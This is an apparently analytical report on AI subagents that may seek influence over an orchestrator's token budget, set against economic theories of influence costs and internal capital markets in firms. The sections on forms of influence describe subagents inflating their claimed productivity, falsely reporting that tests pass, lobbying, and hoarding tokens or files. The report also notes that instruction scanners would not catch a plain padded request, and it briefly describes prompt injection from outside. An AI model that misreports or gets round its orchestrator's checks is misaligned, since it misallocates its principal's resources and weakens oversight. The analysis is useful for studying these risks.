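# Influence seeking among AI subagents that compete for an orchestrator's resources

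## How an orchestrator divides resources among subagents

Many AI systems now work as teams of language models. One model, the orchestrator, splits a large task into parts, assigns each part to another model instance, called a subagent, and combines the results the subagents report back. The principal is the user or developer the whole system works for. The orchestrator also decides which tools each subagent gets, how much say it has in the final answer, and how many tokens it can use. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill by the token. These resources make up the subagent's allocation.

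Company divisions depend on a head office for money and staff, and economists have long studied how people in those divisions try to influence it. Influence seeking among subagents would be the AI counterpart, in which a subagent overstates its needs, argues for its own importance or hoards resources, and the orchestrator allocates resources poorly as a result. One important difference is that contracts do much to set incentives in a firm, while the reward function sets them in an agent system (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*). Even then, nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimizing (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). Whether subagents seek resources at all therefore depends on their training.

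### What there is to divide

A subagent is usually a new instance of the same sort of model as the orchestrator. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding tool, describes a subagent as an isolated instance with its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The developer or the orchestrator then decides what the subagent can use. The settings in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* include its tools, its model, the number of turns it may take and its reasoning effort. Research systems use similar settings. *AOrchestra* (2026) defines each subagent by an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model, and trains the orchestrator to weigh performance against resource use, which can be measured in tokens, tool calls, delay or money.

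Tokens are the obvious scarce resource. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so the tokens one subagent uses are unavailable to the others. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes an orchestrator that runs up to 300 subagents at once and uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

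The orchestrator's attention is also scarce, and a bigger token budget does little to change that. In the design of *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026), subagents queue for the orchestrator's attention. It loads one subagent's full context, steers that subagent, and accepts no other request until the session ends. Selection of a subagent's output and the weight given to it are even scarcer. If three subagents propose incompatible fixes for a bug, at most one goes into the code, however cheap computing becomes.

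### Judgment, rules, confidence and bids

The most common method is to let the orchestrator decide. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude decides when to call a subagent by reading a short description of its purpose, and when it calls the subagent that searches a codebase, it also chooses how thorough the search should be, from quick to very thorough. *E³-Orch* (2026) gives its orchestrator somewhat more information, in a profile of each subagent's capabilities, cost and tools.

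Fixed rules usually limit the orchestrator's judgment. The defaults in OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide for its coding tool Codex, allow six open agents at a time, bar subagents from starting other subagents, and stop each worker in a batch job after 30 minutes. In that guide, Codex starts subagents only when the user asks. In a newer edition from OpenAI, ChatGPT can delegate on its own initiative at the highest reasoning setting, so more is being left to the orchestrator's judgment.

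An orchestrator can also use the confidence that subagents report. Several subagents answer the same question, each gives a probability that its answer is right, and the orchestrator picks the answer with the highest probability or gives it the most weight. Or the orchestrator can take bids, where each subagent offers part of its stock of credits for a tool or a block of tokens.

These methods differ in how much they rely on information from the subagents. An equal split uses none, so a subagent has nothing to influence. Allocation by confidence or bids relies directly on what the subagents report. Allocation by the orchestrator's judgment falls in between, because a developer typically writes the description that gets a subagent its first assignment, but once work is under way the orchestrator judges largely by what the subagents return.

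### How well models allocate

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in three steps in *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They began with the assignment problem, in which a table lists what each agent would charge for each task and the model must match agents to tasks at the lowest total cost. They checked the model's answers against those of the Hungarian algorithm, an exact method. Larger models produced valid and optimal assignments more often, but cost more to run.

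The second experiment used CuisineWorld, a simulated kitchen in which agents fetch ingredients, cook and deliver orders before they expire. The researchers compared one model dictating every action (their "orchestrator", a narrower use of the word than this report's) with a planner that wrote a general plan whenever an order came in or went out and let the workers choose their own actions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet dictated every action for six agents, they completed 98 orders for $27.10, or about 3.6 orders per dollar. When it acted as planner and the workers ran on a cheaper open model, they completed 77 for $15.90, or about 4.8 per dollar. Six agents running on the cheaper model with no central direction completed 40 orders for $26.

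The third experiment matters most for the question of influence. Amayuelas and colleagues put workers of unequal ability under one planner. In some runs the planner had to work out each worker's abilities for itself, and it struggled. In others the researchers gave it each worker's success rate, and orders per dollar rose markedly, especially when the team included weak workers. The success rates came from the researchers' records of earlier runs, not from the workers. The experiment shows that accurate information about ability helps an allocator considerably, but it doesn't show what happens when that information comes from workers who stand to gain from the allocation.

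These were models of early 2025, and current ones would surely do better on the assignment problem, but more recent work still finds a weakness in budgeting. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) gave a model a fixed sum to divide among four phases of a coding job: planning, breaking the problem down, writing the code and refining it. In one condition, the model named a split directly. In the other, it estimated how many tokens each phase would need to reach about half and about nine tenths of the achievable quality. The researchers fitted a curve with diminishing returns through those points, and a small solver divided the money so that the last dollar spent on each funded phase brought the same improvement.

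On 150 coding problems, with half the budget of an unconstrained run, the better version of the solver kept 94.4% of the unconstrained quality, while the model's own split of the budget kept 88.1%. The model seems to have done worse because it hardly adapted to the difficulty of the task. It always put about a quarter of the budget into writing code and half into refining. Most of these runs used GPT-4o, now an old model, as the allocator, but the ranking was the same when the researchers used newer open models.

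An equal split is reasonable when a task's phases matter about equally. It lowered scores by five to six points on the coding tasks, where refinement should have received far more than a quarter of the resources, but had essentially no effect on scores in a question-answering task whose three phases were similarly important.

### Why the orchestrator depends on reports

In Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's setup, a single model made all the estimates before work began. Once subagents are running, they have most of the relevant information, such as whether a search has stopped producing useful results or whether a failing test needs another five minutes or another day. The orchestrator sees little of this directly. In Anthropic's system, a subagent returns only its final message, not its intermediate steps. Moonshot AI's subagents likewise report only their key conclusions. In *Dynamic Attentional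 Context Scoping*, a subagent's status entry contains at most 100 tokens on its latest output and an urgency rating of low, medium or high.

An orchestrator could read everything its subagents produce, but the text would take up space in its context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session with four subagents in which a casual status check twice pulled a subagent's whole transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the orchestrator's context, where it stayed for every later turn. Garg advises against fetching a transcript to answer a light question. This is one engineer's account of one session, but any orchestrator that reads all of its subagents' work gives up much of the benefit of delegating it.

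Letting subagents ask for resources can also improve performance. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the orchestrator gives each subagent a subgoal, a context, tools and an execution budget. The subagent can pause at any point to request changes, and each request includes its progress and uncertainty, the changes it needs, and the tool outputs that support them. When tools were removed at random mid-task, the system recovered in 92% of cases, after a mean delay of 1.67 steps. Checks by the orchestrator at fixed intervals worked better when they were more frequent, but frequent checks added overhead and could interrupt useful work. Across three benchmarks, the system beat the strongest alternative by an average of 9.1% in relative terms.

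A channel for requesting resources is useful, but a subagent could also use it to ask for budget it doesn't need. The orchestrator can check a request against the tool outputs sent to support it, although the subagent chooses which ones to send.

### An example with two subagents

Suppose the orchestrator has 100 units to divide, each worth a thousand tokens. Subagent A turns *x* units into work worth 6√*x*, and subagent B turns *x* units into work worth 8√*x*. The square root models diminishing returns, as in Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's curves, and the numbers 6 and 8 are the subagents' productivities. The total value is the sum of the values of the two subagents' work.

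Giving one more unit to a subagent with productivity *a* that already has *x* units adds about *a*/(2√*x*) in value. The best split makes this figure equal for both subagents, since otherwise the orchestrator could gain by moving a unit from one to the other. The shares are therefore proportional to the squared productivities, here 36 to 64. At that split, an extra unit adds 0.5 in value for either subagent, and the total value is 36 + 64 = 100.

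Now let the orchestrator know B's productivity but rely on A's word for A's.

| A claims | Units to A | Units to B | Value from A | Value from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | 36 | 64 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 42.4 | 56.6 | 99.0 |
| 12 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 49.9 | 44.4 | 94.3 |

The modest exaggeration does the principal almost no harm. A gains 6.4, B loses 7.4, and the total drops by one. Shifting a few units near the best split barely changes the total, so a principal who watches only the total would have trouble noticing. If A instead reports double its true figure, its value rises from 36 to 49.9, but the total falls to 94.3, and an extra unit would be worth twice as much with B as with A.

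An orchestrator that splits resources equally without asking for reports also achieves 99.0, the same result as in the middle row. Any claim above 8 leaves the principal worse off than this equal split.

The example assumes that A benefits when its own output rises from 36 to 49.9. This is true if training or later selection scores A on its own output, but if A is scored on the total output, the exaggeration hurts A along with everyone else.

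### Three forms of influence activity

An influence activity is anything a member of an organization does, beyond the work itself, to sway a decision in its own favour. Among subagents, it can take three forms.

A subagent misreports when it states needs, confidence or results that its own information doesn't support. A's claim of 12 is an example, as is a report that all tests pass when the subagent ran only half of them.

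A subagent lobbies when it puts effort into persuading the orchestrator, or trades favours for an allocation. It can do this without saying anything false. If A uses 6 of its 36 units to explain why its part deserves more, the remaining 30 produce work worth 32.9 instead of 36, so the system loses 3.1 even if the orchestrator ignores the explanation.

Hoarding means keeping resources, information or a position that would do more good elsewhere in the system. Subagent A might finish early and keep its spare tokens while subagent B runs short, or it might omit a file that B needs from its report.

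A subagent that honestly misjudges its task may also claim 12, and language models often misjudge tasks. An observer can rarely tell whether the claim matches the subagent's own information, but can vary the stakes. When the answer has no consequences for the subagent, an influence activity should shrink, while an honest mistake should stay about the same.

The direction of the errors also matters. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen added independent random noise of 50% to their curve estimates, the mean score fell by only 1.4 points, a drop within the range of chance. When they instead swapped the curves among the phases, so that money systematically went to the wrong phases, the score fell by 2.6 points and the advantage over the model's own split was no longer significant. The experiment did not involve exaggerated claims, but a subagent that pads its claim also produces a systematic error.

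Attacks by outsiders are a separate problem. An outsider may plant instructions in a web page, which a subagent may copy into its report and the orchestrator may then follow. These attacks benefit someone outside the system, and the defences against them look for foreign text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code scans each subagent's final message for passages shaped like instructions, such as imitations of the system's own control tags, and disarms or flags them without removing or rewording anything. The scan would not catch a plain sentence saying that the job needs twice as many tokens.

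## Influence costs in human organizations

The economic theory of influence began with the question of why one huge firm doesn't run the whole economy. A large firm can apparently do whatever a group of small firms can do, and can also coordinate the work where that helps. The large firm's head office could buy a successful company, leave it alone, and step in only when this would raise total profit. The economist Oliver Williamson called this policy selective intervention. If it worked, adding a central authority would never do any harm.

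The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990) that a firm can't rely on its head office to intervene only when that is efficient. A head office with the authority to make efficient interventions can also make inefficient ones, and some people inside the firm would gain from those. These people will spend effort trying to bring about the inefficient interventions, and their colleagues will spend effort trying to prevent them. The firm can restrict the head office's authority, but then it loses some good interventions.

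### Why a good boss can't just ignore lobbying

Some misuse of authority starts with managers themselves, who meddle because managing is their job, promote their protégés, or take bribes. An honest and sensible manager would avoid most of this, but subordinates would still try to influence the manager's decisions.

Bosses often need information from the people who lobby them, which makes it hard to ignore all attempts at influence and punish the worst. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, Milgrom and Roberts (1988) assume that only people with a personal stake in a decision have direct access to the information it requires. Their 1990 chapter gives the example of the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces to explain what they need. Congress knows that the forces may slant their answers, but it can't separate real concerns about security from career ambitions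 and rivalry between the services.

A promise to ignore influence is also hard to keep. Suppose a firm promises to promote its most productive worker, so that everyone works hard. By the time the position opens up, the work is done, and the firm would rather promote whoever has the best training and credentials for the new job. Workers foresee this and polish their credentials at the expense of their current work. The firm would do better if it could commit to its promise, but it can't do so while the boss keeps the right to make exceptions.

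Employees must also care about the outcome. They wouldn't if they could change jobs without losing anything, or if their contracts compensated them for every later decision that hurt them. Milgrom (1988) points out in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that employees often lose something by changing jobs and that efficient contracts usually don't provide this compensation. Employees therefore have a stake in the outcome whenever an executive has discretion, and they waste time trying to influence it.

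### The parts of an influence cost

In Milgrom and Roberts's 1990 chapter, influence costs include the time and ingenuity people put into influencing decisions instead of working. They also include the harm from worse decisions the firm makes because employees distort or withhold information, and the losses caused by the firm's precautions against influence. For example, a firm that restricts communication to prevent lobbying will miss useful information, and a firm that promotes by seniority will put some less qualified people in important posts.

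Firms have to trade these losses off against each other. Milgrom and Roberts describe Japanese firms that involve employees heavily in decisions while giving them little reason to slant those decisions. Key staff have jobs for life, pay differs little among people of the same age, and promotion depends largely on seniority, so an employee gains little from winning an argument about where to invest.

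Their main case of failed selective intervention is Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate. It bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had been paying its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive explained that the company had to ensure "internal equity" and apply one standard of pay to everybody. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its explorationists and 19% of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

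Milgrom and Roberts suspect a mixture of influence and error. Employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have envied Houston's pay, or executives may not have believed Houston's warnings about cutting it. The case doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it illustrates the theory without testing it. Either way, the damage was possible only because someone at the top had the power to change Houston's pay.

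If sharing a boss encourages units to lobby, a firm can reduce the lobbying by putting them under separate bosses. *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) applies this idea to units in decline. When layoffs are likely, people in a firm with several units have more reason to lobby, and this extra influence cost would be smaller or absent in a firm with a single focus. Meyer and colleagues use this to help explain why firms tend to sell their weak units, often to buyers already in a related business. A university can get part of the same effect without selling anything by making each school cover its costs from its own revenue. Professors can still complain that another school pays better, but the university can't easily move money between schools.

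### A contest for a prize of 40

Economists often study how much rivals would waste by using a model called a contest. They developed it for rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture wealth instead of creating it. *Distributional conflict in organizations* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2007) applies the model to units inside a firm.

Suppose two departments compete for a budget worth 40, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends on lobbying. If department A spends *x* and department B spends *y*, A is left with

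40*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of lobbying brings A about 40*y*/(*x* + *y*)² and costs it 1, so A keeps spending until the two are equal. The departments are alike, so in equilibrium *x* = *y*. The condition becomes 40/(4*x*) = 1, so each spends 10 and together they spend 20, half the prize. Each receives a budget of 20, the same as if neither had lobbied, and so ends up 10 worse off.

Neither department gains by cutting back alone. If B spends 10 and A drops to 5, A's share falls to 13.3 and its net gain falls from 10 to 8.3.

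With *N* rivals, the total waste is 40(*N* − 1)/*N*, so it grows as rivals are added, even though each one spends less. Four rivals spend 7.5 each and waste 30 in total, while ten spend 3.6 each and waste 36.

The waste also depends on how strongly lobbying affects the allocation. In Inderst and colleagues' model, shares depend on spending raised to a power between 0 and 1, and the total waste is proportional to that power. If shares follow the square root of spending, for example, two rivals waste only 10. An allocator who responds less to lobbying gets less of it. But all lobbying is waste in this model, because the prize is fixed and the allocator learns nothing useful from it.

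### More layers can mean less lobbying

Milgrom and Roberts expected extra layers of management to increase influence costs, since each layer adds executives worth lobbying. Inderst and colleagues show that extra layers can instead reduce these costs.

Suppose the four rivals who waste 30 are split into two divisions of two. The divisions first compete for shares of the 40, and then the two members of each division compete for what it won. Each pair wastes half of its division's share, as in the contest between two departments, for a total of 20. An extra unit of budget for the division is worth only a quarter of a unit to each member, who gets half of it and loses half of that competing with the other member. Members therefore have little reason to lobby for their division, and they would also rather leave the effort to their colleague. The contest between divisions wastes only 5, which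 brings the total to 25.

By the same formulas, total waste also falls as the groups get smaller. Eight rivals waste 35 in a single contest, 31.25 in two divisions of four, and 27.5 in four divisions of two. Inderst and colleagues use this to explain why large American companies of the 1920s, such as DuPont and General Motors, replaced a few big departments for functions like manufacturing and sales with divisions for each product or region. In their model, organizing by product wastes less once a firm has more products than functions.

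This result has limits. If lobbying partly takes the form of favours or bribes that middle managers enjoy, those managers will fight for bigger budgets to attract more of them, and a flat organization can then be better. Layers can also distort the allocation. Members of a large division leave more of the lobbying to one another and lose more in their internal fights, so in the model small divisions get more than their share. In an earlier paper, *Influence costs and hierarchy* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2005), the hierarchy with the lowest influence costs is strongly asymmetric. But if departments differ in productivity and have diminishing returns, like the two subagents in the example above, a symmetric hierarchy with higher influence costs can be better overall.

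According to the 2007 paper, selling off one of a firm's two divisions reduces influence costs when the divisions are the same size, but increases them when their sizes differ enough. The increase occurs because, before the sale, the smaller division's lobbying had left the larger one with little to fight over internally.

### Three remedies, with pay last

Milgrom and Roberts's 1988 essay describes three ways an organization can discourage influence seeking. It can limit access to decision makers and participation in decisions, change its decision criteria to favour people who do productive work well, or use financial incentives to direct people's effort. In the promotion example, the firm could stop candidates from pleading their case, give more weight to current output than to credentials, or pay a bonus for output that offsets the appeal of the promotion. Milgrom and Roberts show that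 an efficiently designed organization always adjusts access and criteria first and uses pay only as a last resort.

We can see why this order makes sense by comparing how much a small amount of each remedy lowers the total. In the example of the two subagents, the best split was 36 to 64. Suppose the allocator goes only halfway from equal shares to the split that the subagents' claims imply. If both are honest, A gets 43 units and B gets 57, and the total falls by just 0.3. But the change cuts A's gain from claiming a productivity of 8 by about half, from 6.4 under the original criteria to 3.1.

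If the allocator left its criteria alone, a bonus for honesty would have to outweigh the full 6.4, and the firm would have to pay it even if nobody ever planned to exaggerate. Tying pay to measured output also means that bad luck can cost human employees money, and they usually want higher pay to accept that risk. It also gives employees who can distort the measurement a new reason to do so. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap ways of reducing the temptation and pay only to deal with what remains.

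Limiting access can also do little harm at first, since a boss can start by refusing the meetings that produce the least information. The harm grows as the boss shuts out better-informed people. Changing the criteria also does more harm as the allocation moves further from the best one.

### When a rigid rule beats judgment

The extreme version of these remedies is a fixed rule that leaves nothing to decide. According to Milgrom, such limits on discretion are most useful for decisions that matter a great deal to the people affected but little to the organization as a whole.

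The two-subagent example fits this description when the productivities are 6 and 8. If they are 2.8 and 9.6 instead, the best split is about 8 to 92, and the total value is again 100.

| Productivities of A and B | Total with perfect judgment | Total with equal shares | Gain from judgment | What B loses under equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 100 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 and 9.6 | 100 | 87.7 | 12.3 | 24.3 |

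With productivities of 6 and 8, B has more than seven times as much at stake as the system does. Even a little lobbying can cancel the benefit of judgment. If A diverts just two of its 36 units from work to persuasion, the system loses the 1.0 that judgment gained over equal shares. With productivities of 2.8 and 9.6, judgment can withstand much more lobbying, since B could divert about 23 of its 92 units before equal shares did as well. So an allocator needs to know roughly how unequal its claimants' productivities are, but not their exact values, to choose between a rule and judgment.

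*An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013) studies a similar choice when the boss lacks information. One manager controls two decisions that also affect a second manager, who would prefer different ones. Neither manager knows the relevant facts for certain. Under an open-door policy, both see some evidence, such as customer focus group results, before the first manager decides. The second manager can bias this evidence beforehand, perhaps by rewording the questions, but this takes time away from other work.

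In equilibrium, the amount of tilting is the product of four quantities: the number of decisions the second manager doesn't control, how much that manager cares about them, how far apart the two managers' preferred decisions are, and how much weight the boss puts on the evidence. The boss puts more weight on more informative evidence, so the manager manipulates it more. IBM's personal computer division illustrates the effect of losing control. After IBM reduced the division's power in 1984, its head regularly spent several days a week at headquarters dealing with internal politics and seeking approval, according to a history that Powell cites.

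The boss in Powell's model knows how much tilting to expect from the second manager, corrects for it, and makes the same decisions as with honest evidence. The manager has to tilt the evidence anyway, because the boss would apply the same correction to honest evidence and so overcorrect. The only loss is the time spent on influence.

Under a closed-door policy, no new evidence arrives, and the boss decides on prior knowledge alone. Suppose both managers care equally, with a weight of 1 in Powell's formulas. Suppose also that prior knowledge and the new evidence are equally precise, each with an error variance of 1. Giving up the evidence then lowers the managers' combined payoff by 1, while influence lowers it by half the square of the distance between their preferred decisions. If that distance is 1, the loss from influence is 0.5, and the door should stay open. If it is 2, the loss is 2,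 and a closed door is better.

Once the closed door has prevented influence, both managers would like to look at the evidence at the last minute, so they again have trouble keeping their promises. Powell lists some ways firms commit themselves. Executives may fill their schedules, work far from the people who want their attention, or decide before the useful information arrives. They can also hand the decision to someone who follows the rules strictly.

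Powell's model could also explain why firms with apparently bad management practices tend to have lower sales and profits, a pattern found in a large survey by the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen. In Powell's account, serious internal disagreement could cause both the poor results and the rigid practices, and making such a firm more open would reduce its performance further. This explanation assumes that firms choose their practices well. Powell accepts that if managers use bad practices by mistake or because they don't know of better ones, outside advice could help.

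### An experiment with equal pay

Influence is hard to measure in real firms because people hide it, so Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015) created small organizations in a laboratory for *On the Merit of Equal Pay*. They divided 248 students into 62 groups, each with one manager and three workers. During five ten-minute periods, group members could add up tables of 36 numbers or browse the internet. Each correct sum added 60 cents to the group's production, and each wrong one subtracted 30 cents.

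The manager always received 40% of production. In half the groups, each worker received 20%. In the other half, the manager divided the remaining 60% among the workers after seeing a figure for each worker's output. In about half the groups of each kind, workers also had a "boost" button that let them inflate the output figure the manager saw. Each use froze the worker's screen for 30 seconds. The manager knew the group's true total, so they could tell that somebody had exaggerated, but usually not who.

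When managers set the pay, 79% of workers used the button at least once, and 55% used it in a typical period. Workers who exaggerated their output by the value of one or two tables received about 3.9 percentage points more of the workers' pay than others with the same true output. Exaggerating by three or more tables brought no detectable gain.

Managers responded by relying less on the output figures. Among managers who looked at the figures, an extra percentage point of apparent contribution raised a worker's share of pay by about 0.57 points without the button and about 0.25 points with it, so real effort earned less.

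| Average production per period | No boost button | Boost button |
|---|---|---|
| Manager sets pay | $18.62 | $16.25 |
| Equal pay | $16.34 | $17.64 |

When managers set pay, the button reduced production by 12.7%. Frozen screens took up only 4.6% of workers' time, so wasted time probably explains just part of the loss. Corgnet and colleagues attribute the fall in production to the weaker rewards for work. This loss corresponds to the cost of a firm's precautions in Milgrom and Roberts's theory.

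The experiment is good evidence that influence reduces the advantage of judgment, but only weak evidence that equal pay then does better. The button significantly changed the comparison between the two pay schemes (*p* = 0.032), but equal pay's lead of $1.39 when the button was available could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.194). About a third of the change came from higher production in the equal-pay groups with the button, an increase that the theory does not explain and that could also be due to chance.

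Equal pay didn't stop the exaggeration either. In a typical period, 36% of workers on equal pay used the button, even though it couldn't raise their share. Curiosity seems an unlikely explanation, because use didn't die out over time. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that people wanted to look good to the manager. If so, removing the money at stake removes only part of the motive, at least among humans.

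### When costly influence is useful

Milgrom and Roberts accept that influence can also benefit an organization. Laux (2005) argues in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting* that a firm should sometimes require it. In Laux's model, a division manager wants headquarters to fund a project. The manager enjoys running any project but prefers a good one. Headquarters approves the project only if the manager first does a set amount of tedious persuasion, such as preparing presentations and detailed financial analyses.

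Suppose the project is equally likely to be good or bad, and that running it is worth 10 to the manager if it is good and 2 if it is bad. If persuading headquarters takes no effort, the manager will propose the project either way, and headquarters learns nothing from the proposal. If it takes effort that the manager values at 6, a manager who knows the project's quality will propose it only if it is good. Headquarters can then judge the project by the manager's willingness to make that effort, even if the presentation contains no useful information.

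The requirement also gives the manager a reason to investigate. At a cost of 6, proposing the project without checking its quality brings an average gain of zero. A manager who learns the quality first gains 4 half the time, so the knowledge is worth 2. If persuasion costs either 4 or 8, the knowledge is worth only 1, because the manager has less to lose by proposing without checking when the cost is low, and few projects are worth proposing when it is high. In Laux's model, the incentive to investigate is strongest when the cost equals the average benefit to the manager, although headquarters may choose a different cost to avoid rejecting good projects or accepting bad ones.

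Laux's argument also holds when the firm can pay for performance. Without a persuasion requirement, headquarters has to reward the manager for admitting that a project is bad, or the manager will propose every project. A requirement can replace this reward. If investigating costs the manager 1 and half of all projects are good, Laux's formulas give an expected wage bill of 3 without the requirement and 2 with it. Headquarters can do even better if the required effort is productive, for example if it approves a project only when the manager agrees to carry it out.

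These benefits depend on several features of Laux's model. The manager personally bears the burden of persuasion, values good projects more than bad ones, and faces no rivals. Headquarters can see how much effort the manager makes and decides how much is enough. In the contest for 40, by contrast, every department values the prize equally and each one's spending provokes the others, so spending is no guide to who should get the money. With the boost button, the manager there couldn't see who had paid for a better figure. Attempts to influence a decision are informative only when people with a good case are more willing to put in effort or money than people with a bad one, and when the decision maker can see that they have done so.

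## How divisions compete for a firm's capital

Most large companies run an internal capital market. The head office collects the money its divisions earn, adds whatever it raises from outside investors, and decides how much each division can invest. This is the decision within a firm that most resembles an orchestrator allocating tokens among its subagents, and economists disagree about how well firms make it.

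Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, makes the case for letting a head office allocate capital among its divisions. A bank can only lend to a business or refuse, but a head office controls its divisions, so it can also move money from one to another, which Stein calls winner-picking. Winner-picking is why judgment did better than equal shares in the earlier example. Stein expects it to work better when the head office oversees a small and focused set of projects.

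The argument holds even if the chief executive is selfish. A chief executive who enjoys running a large company may invest too much overall, but would still rather put a given sum into the most valuable projects. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why a firm would keep funding the wrong division.

### Why a weak division can get too much

Many observers nevertheless thought that conglomerates, firms with several unrelated businesses, gave too much capital to weak divisions and too little to strong ones. Economists call this pattern socialism. Lobbying alone doesn't explain it. In Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts's model of declining units, managers waste time on lobbying but investment stays efficient. A boss who has to give a troublesome manager something extra could pay cash instead, which does less damage than building a factory in the wrong place.

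*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) explains why a chief executive might prefer to reward a manager with capital for their division instead of cash. The model has two divisions, each with its own manager. The chief executive divides the capital and sets the managers' pay, and outside investors finance the firm.

Each division has a productivity θ. In the first period, its manager splits a fixed amount of time between productive work, *e*, and rent-seeking, *r*, which here means building bargaining power. The work produces output worth θ*f*(*e*). In the second period, the chief executive invests capital *I* in the division, which then produces θ*k*(*I*). Both *f* and *k* have diminishing returns.

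Investors get the output, but managers also enjoy running a productive division. In the model, this enjoyment equals a small fraction γ of the division's output. The chief executive's enjoyment equals a fraction φ of the combined output of both divisions.

Rent-seeking brings the manager an outside offer worth *g*(*r*), so after the first period the manager stays only if

*w* + γθ*k*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*),

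where *w* is a cash wage. This is the retention constraint: the wage and the enjoyment of the job must together be worth at least as much as the offer. Scharfstein and Stein assume that losing an experienced manager costs the chief executive more than matching the offer, so she always wants to satisfy the constraint.

Managers of weak divisions have more reason to seek offers. When θ is low, an hour away from work reduces output only slightly. A strong division attracts a lot of capital anyway, so its manager may already prefer the job to any offer they could get.

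The chief executive chooses capital and wages to maximize

φθ₁*k*(*I*₁) − *w*₁ + φθ₂*k*(*I*₂) − *w*₂.

The chief executive bears the full cost of wages but only a fraction φ of the cost of bad investment. This is because she can spend unused wage money on things she likes, such as travel, but investors can make sure she spends the capital budget on physical assets, even though they can't control which division gets them. Scharfstein and Stein show that a milder assumption would also be enough, namely that a chief executive who plans to sell shares soon may hold down wages to make profits look better.

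### A strong division subsidizes a weak one

In the more unequal of the earlier pairs, the divisions have productivities of 2.8 and 9.6 and share 100 units of capital, and *k*(*I*) is √*I*. The best split gives 7.8 units to the weak division and 92.2 to the strong one. If γ and φ are both 0.1, either manager can get an outside offer worth 1.4, but the time this takes reduces first-period output by 2.8 in the weak division and 9.6 in the strong one.

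At the best split, the weak division produces 7.84, which gives its manager enjoyment worth 0.78. Seeking the offer reduces this enjoyment by 0.28, but the chief executive then has to give the manager 1.4 in the second period. That leaves 1.12, so the manager seeks the offer. The strong division's manager already gets 9.2 from staying, so an offer of 1.4 is of no use.

The chief executive now has to give the weak division's manager another 0.62. She could pay it in cash, which would cost her 0.62. Or she could raise the weak division's capital to 25 units, since 0.1 × 2.8 × √25 = 1.4. Total output would fall by 2.9, but her own enjoyment would fall by only 0.29, so she chooses to raise the capital. The strong division loses 17 units, but its manager stays because the job is still worth 8.3.

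| Decision | Capital to weak division | Capital to strong division | Total output | Cash to weak division's manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split, with the rest in cash | 7.8 | 92.2 | 100.00 | 0.62 |
| An owner's choice (φ = 1) | 9.3 | 90.7 | 99.96 | 0.54 |
| The chief executive's choice (φ = 0.1) | 25.0 | 75.0 | 97.14 | 0 |

Even an owner would shift a little capital to the weak division to save some cash, but the chief executive shifts more than ten times as much. Scharfstein and Stein show that, in general, an extra unit of capital can be worth at most 1 + γ/φ times as much in the strong division as in the weak one. The limit is 2 for this chief executive and 1.1 for an owner, so a chief executive with a greater stake in the firm's output allocates capital better.

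The subsidy also depends on the divisions being unequal. If both are weak, both managers seek offers, and the chief executive has to compensate each manager in cash for any capital she takes away. She gains nothing by moving capital, so she invests efficiently and pays both in cash. With two middling divisions, each manager might seek offers only because the other does, for fear of losing capital, even though both would be better off if neither did.

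### Outside offers, scorched earth and keeping the peace

Managers might seek outside offers, which Scharfstein and Stein call résumé-polishing, by going to industry conferences or accepting needless speaking engagements. In their other version of rent-seeking, "scorched earth", managers make themselves hard to replace, for example by hiding information or setting up accounts that nobody else can follow. Their outside offer stays at zero, but the division's output would fall by *g*(*r*) under a successor.

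The two versions give broadly similar results, but they differ in how much bargaining power the manager needs. A manager with a good outside offer gains even if the chief executive makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, because the proposal has to match that offer. A manager who is merely hard to replace gains only by bargaining for a share of what the firm would lose if the manager left.

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, also predict that strong divisions will subsidize weak ones, but for a different reason. In their model, the head office acts for the shareholders but has limited power over the divisions. Each of two divisions can make an investment that benefits the whole firm if both cooperate, or one that serves its own manager. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research,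 gives the example of Gucci handbags and perfume. Both lines gain if both protect the brand, but either could raise its own profits by letting quality slip.

Managers are more tempted to serve themselves when their divisions differ greatly in resources or opportunities. The head office can restore cooperation by moving money to the division with worse opportunities. When the divisions are similar, it can move money to the one with better opportunities, as in Stein's model.

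In Rajan and colleagues' model, the subsidy is the best a well-meaning head office can do, whereas in Scharfstein and Stein's, investors would want to stop it. Both models predict more trouble when divisions are unequal, but only Scharfstein and Stein's predicts that a chief executive with a larger stake in the firm will do better.

### Evidence from conglomerates

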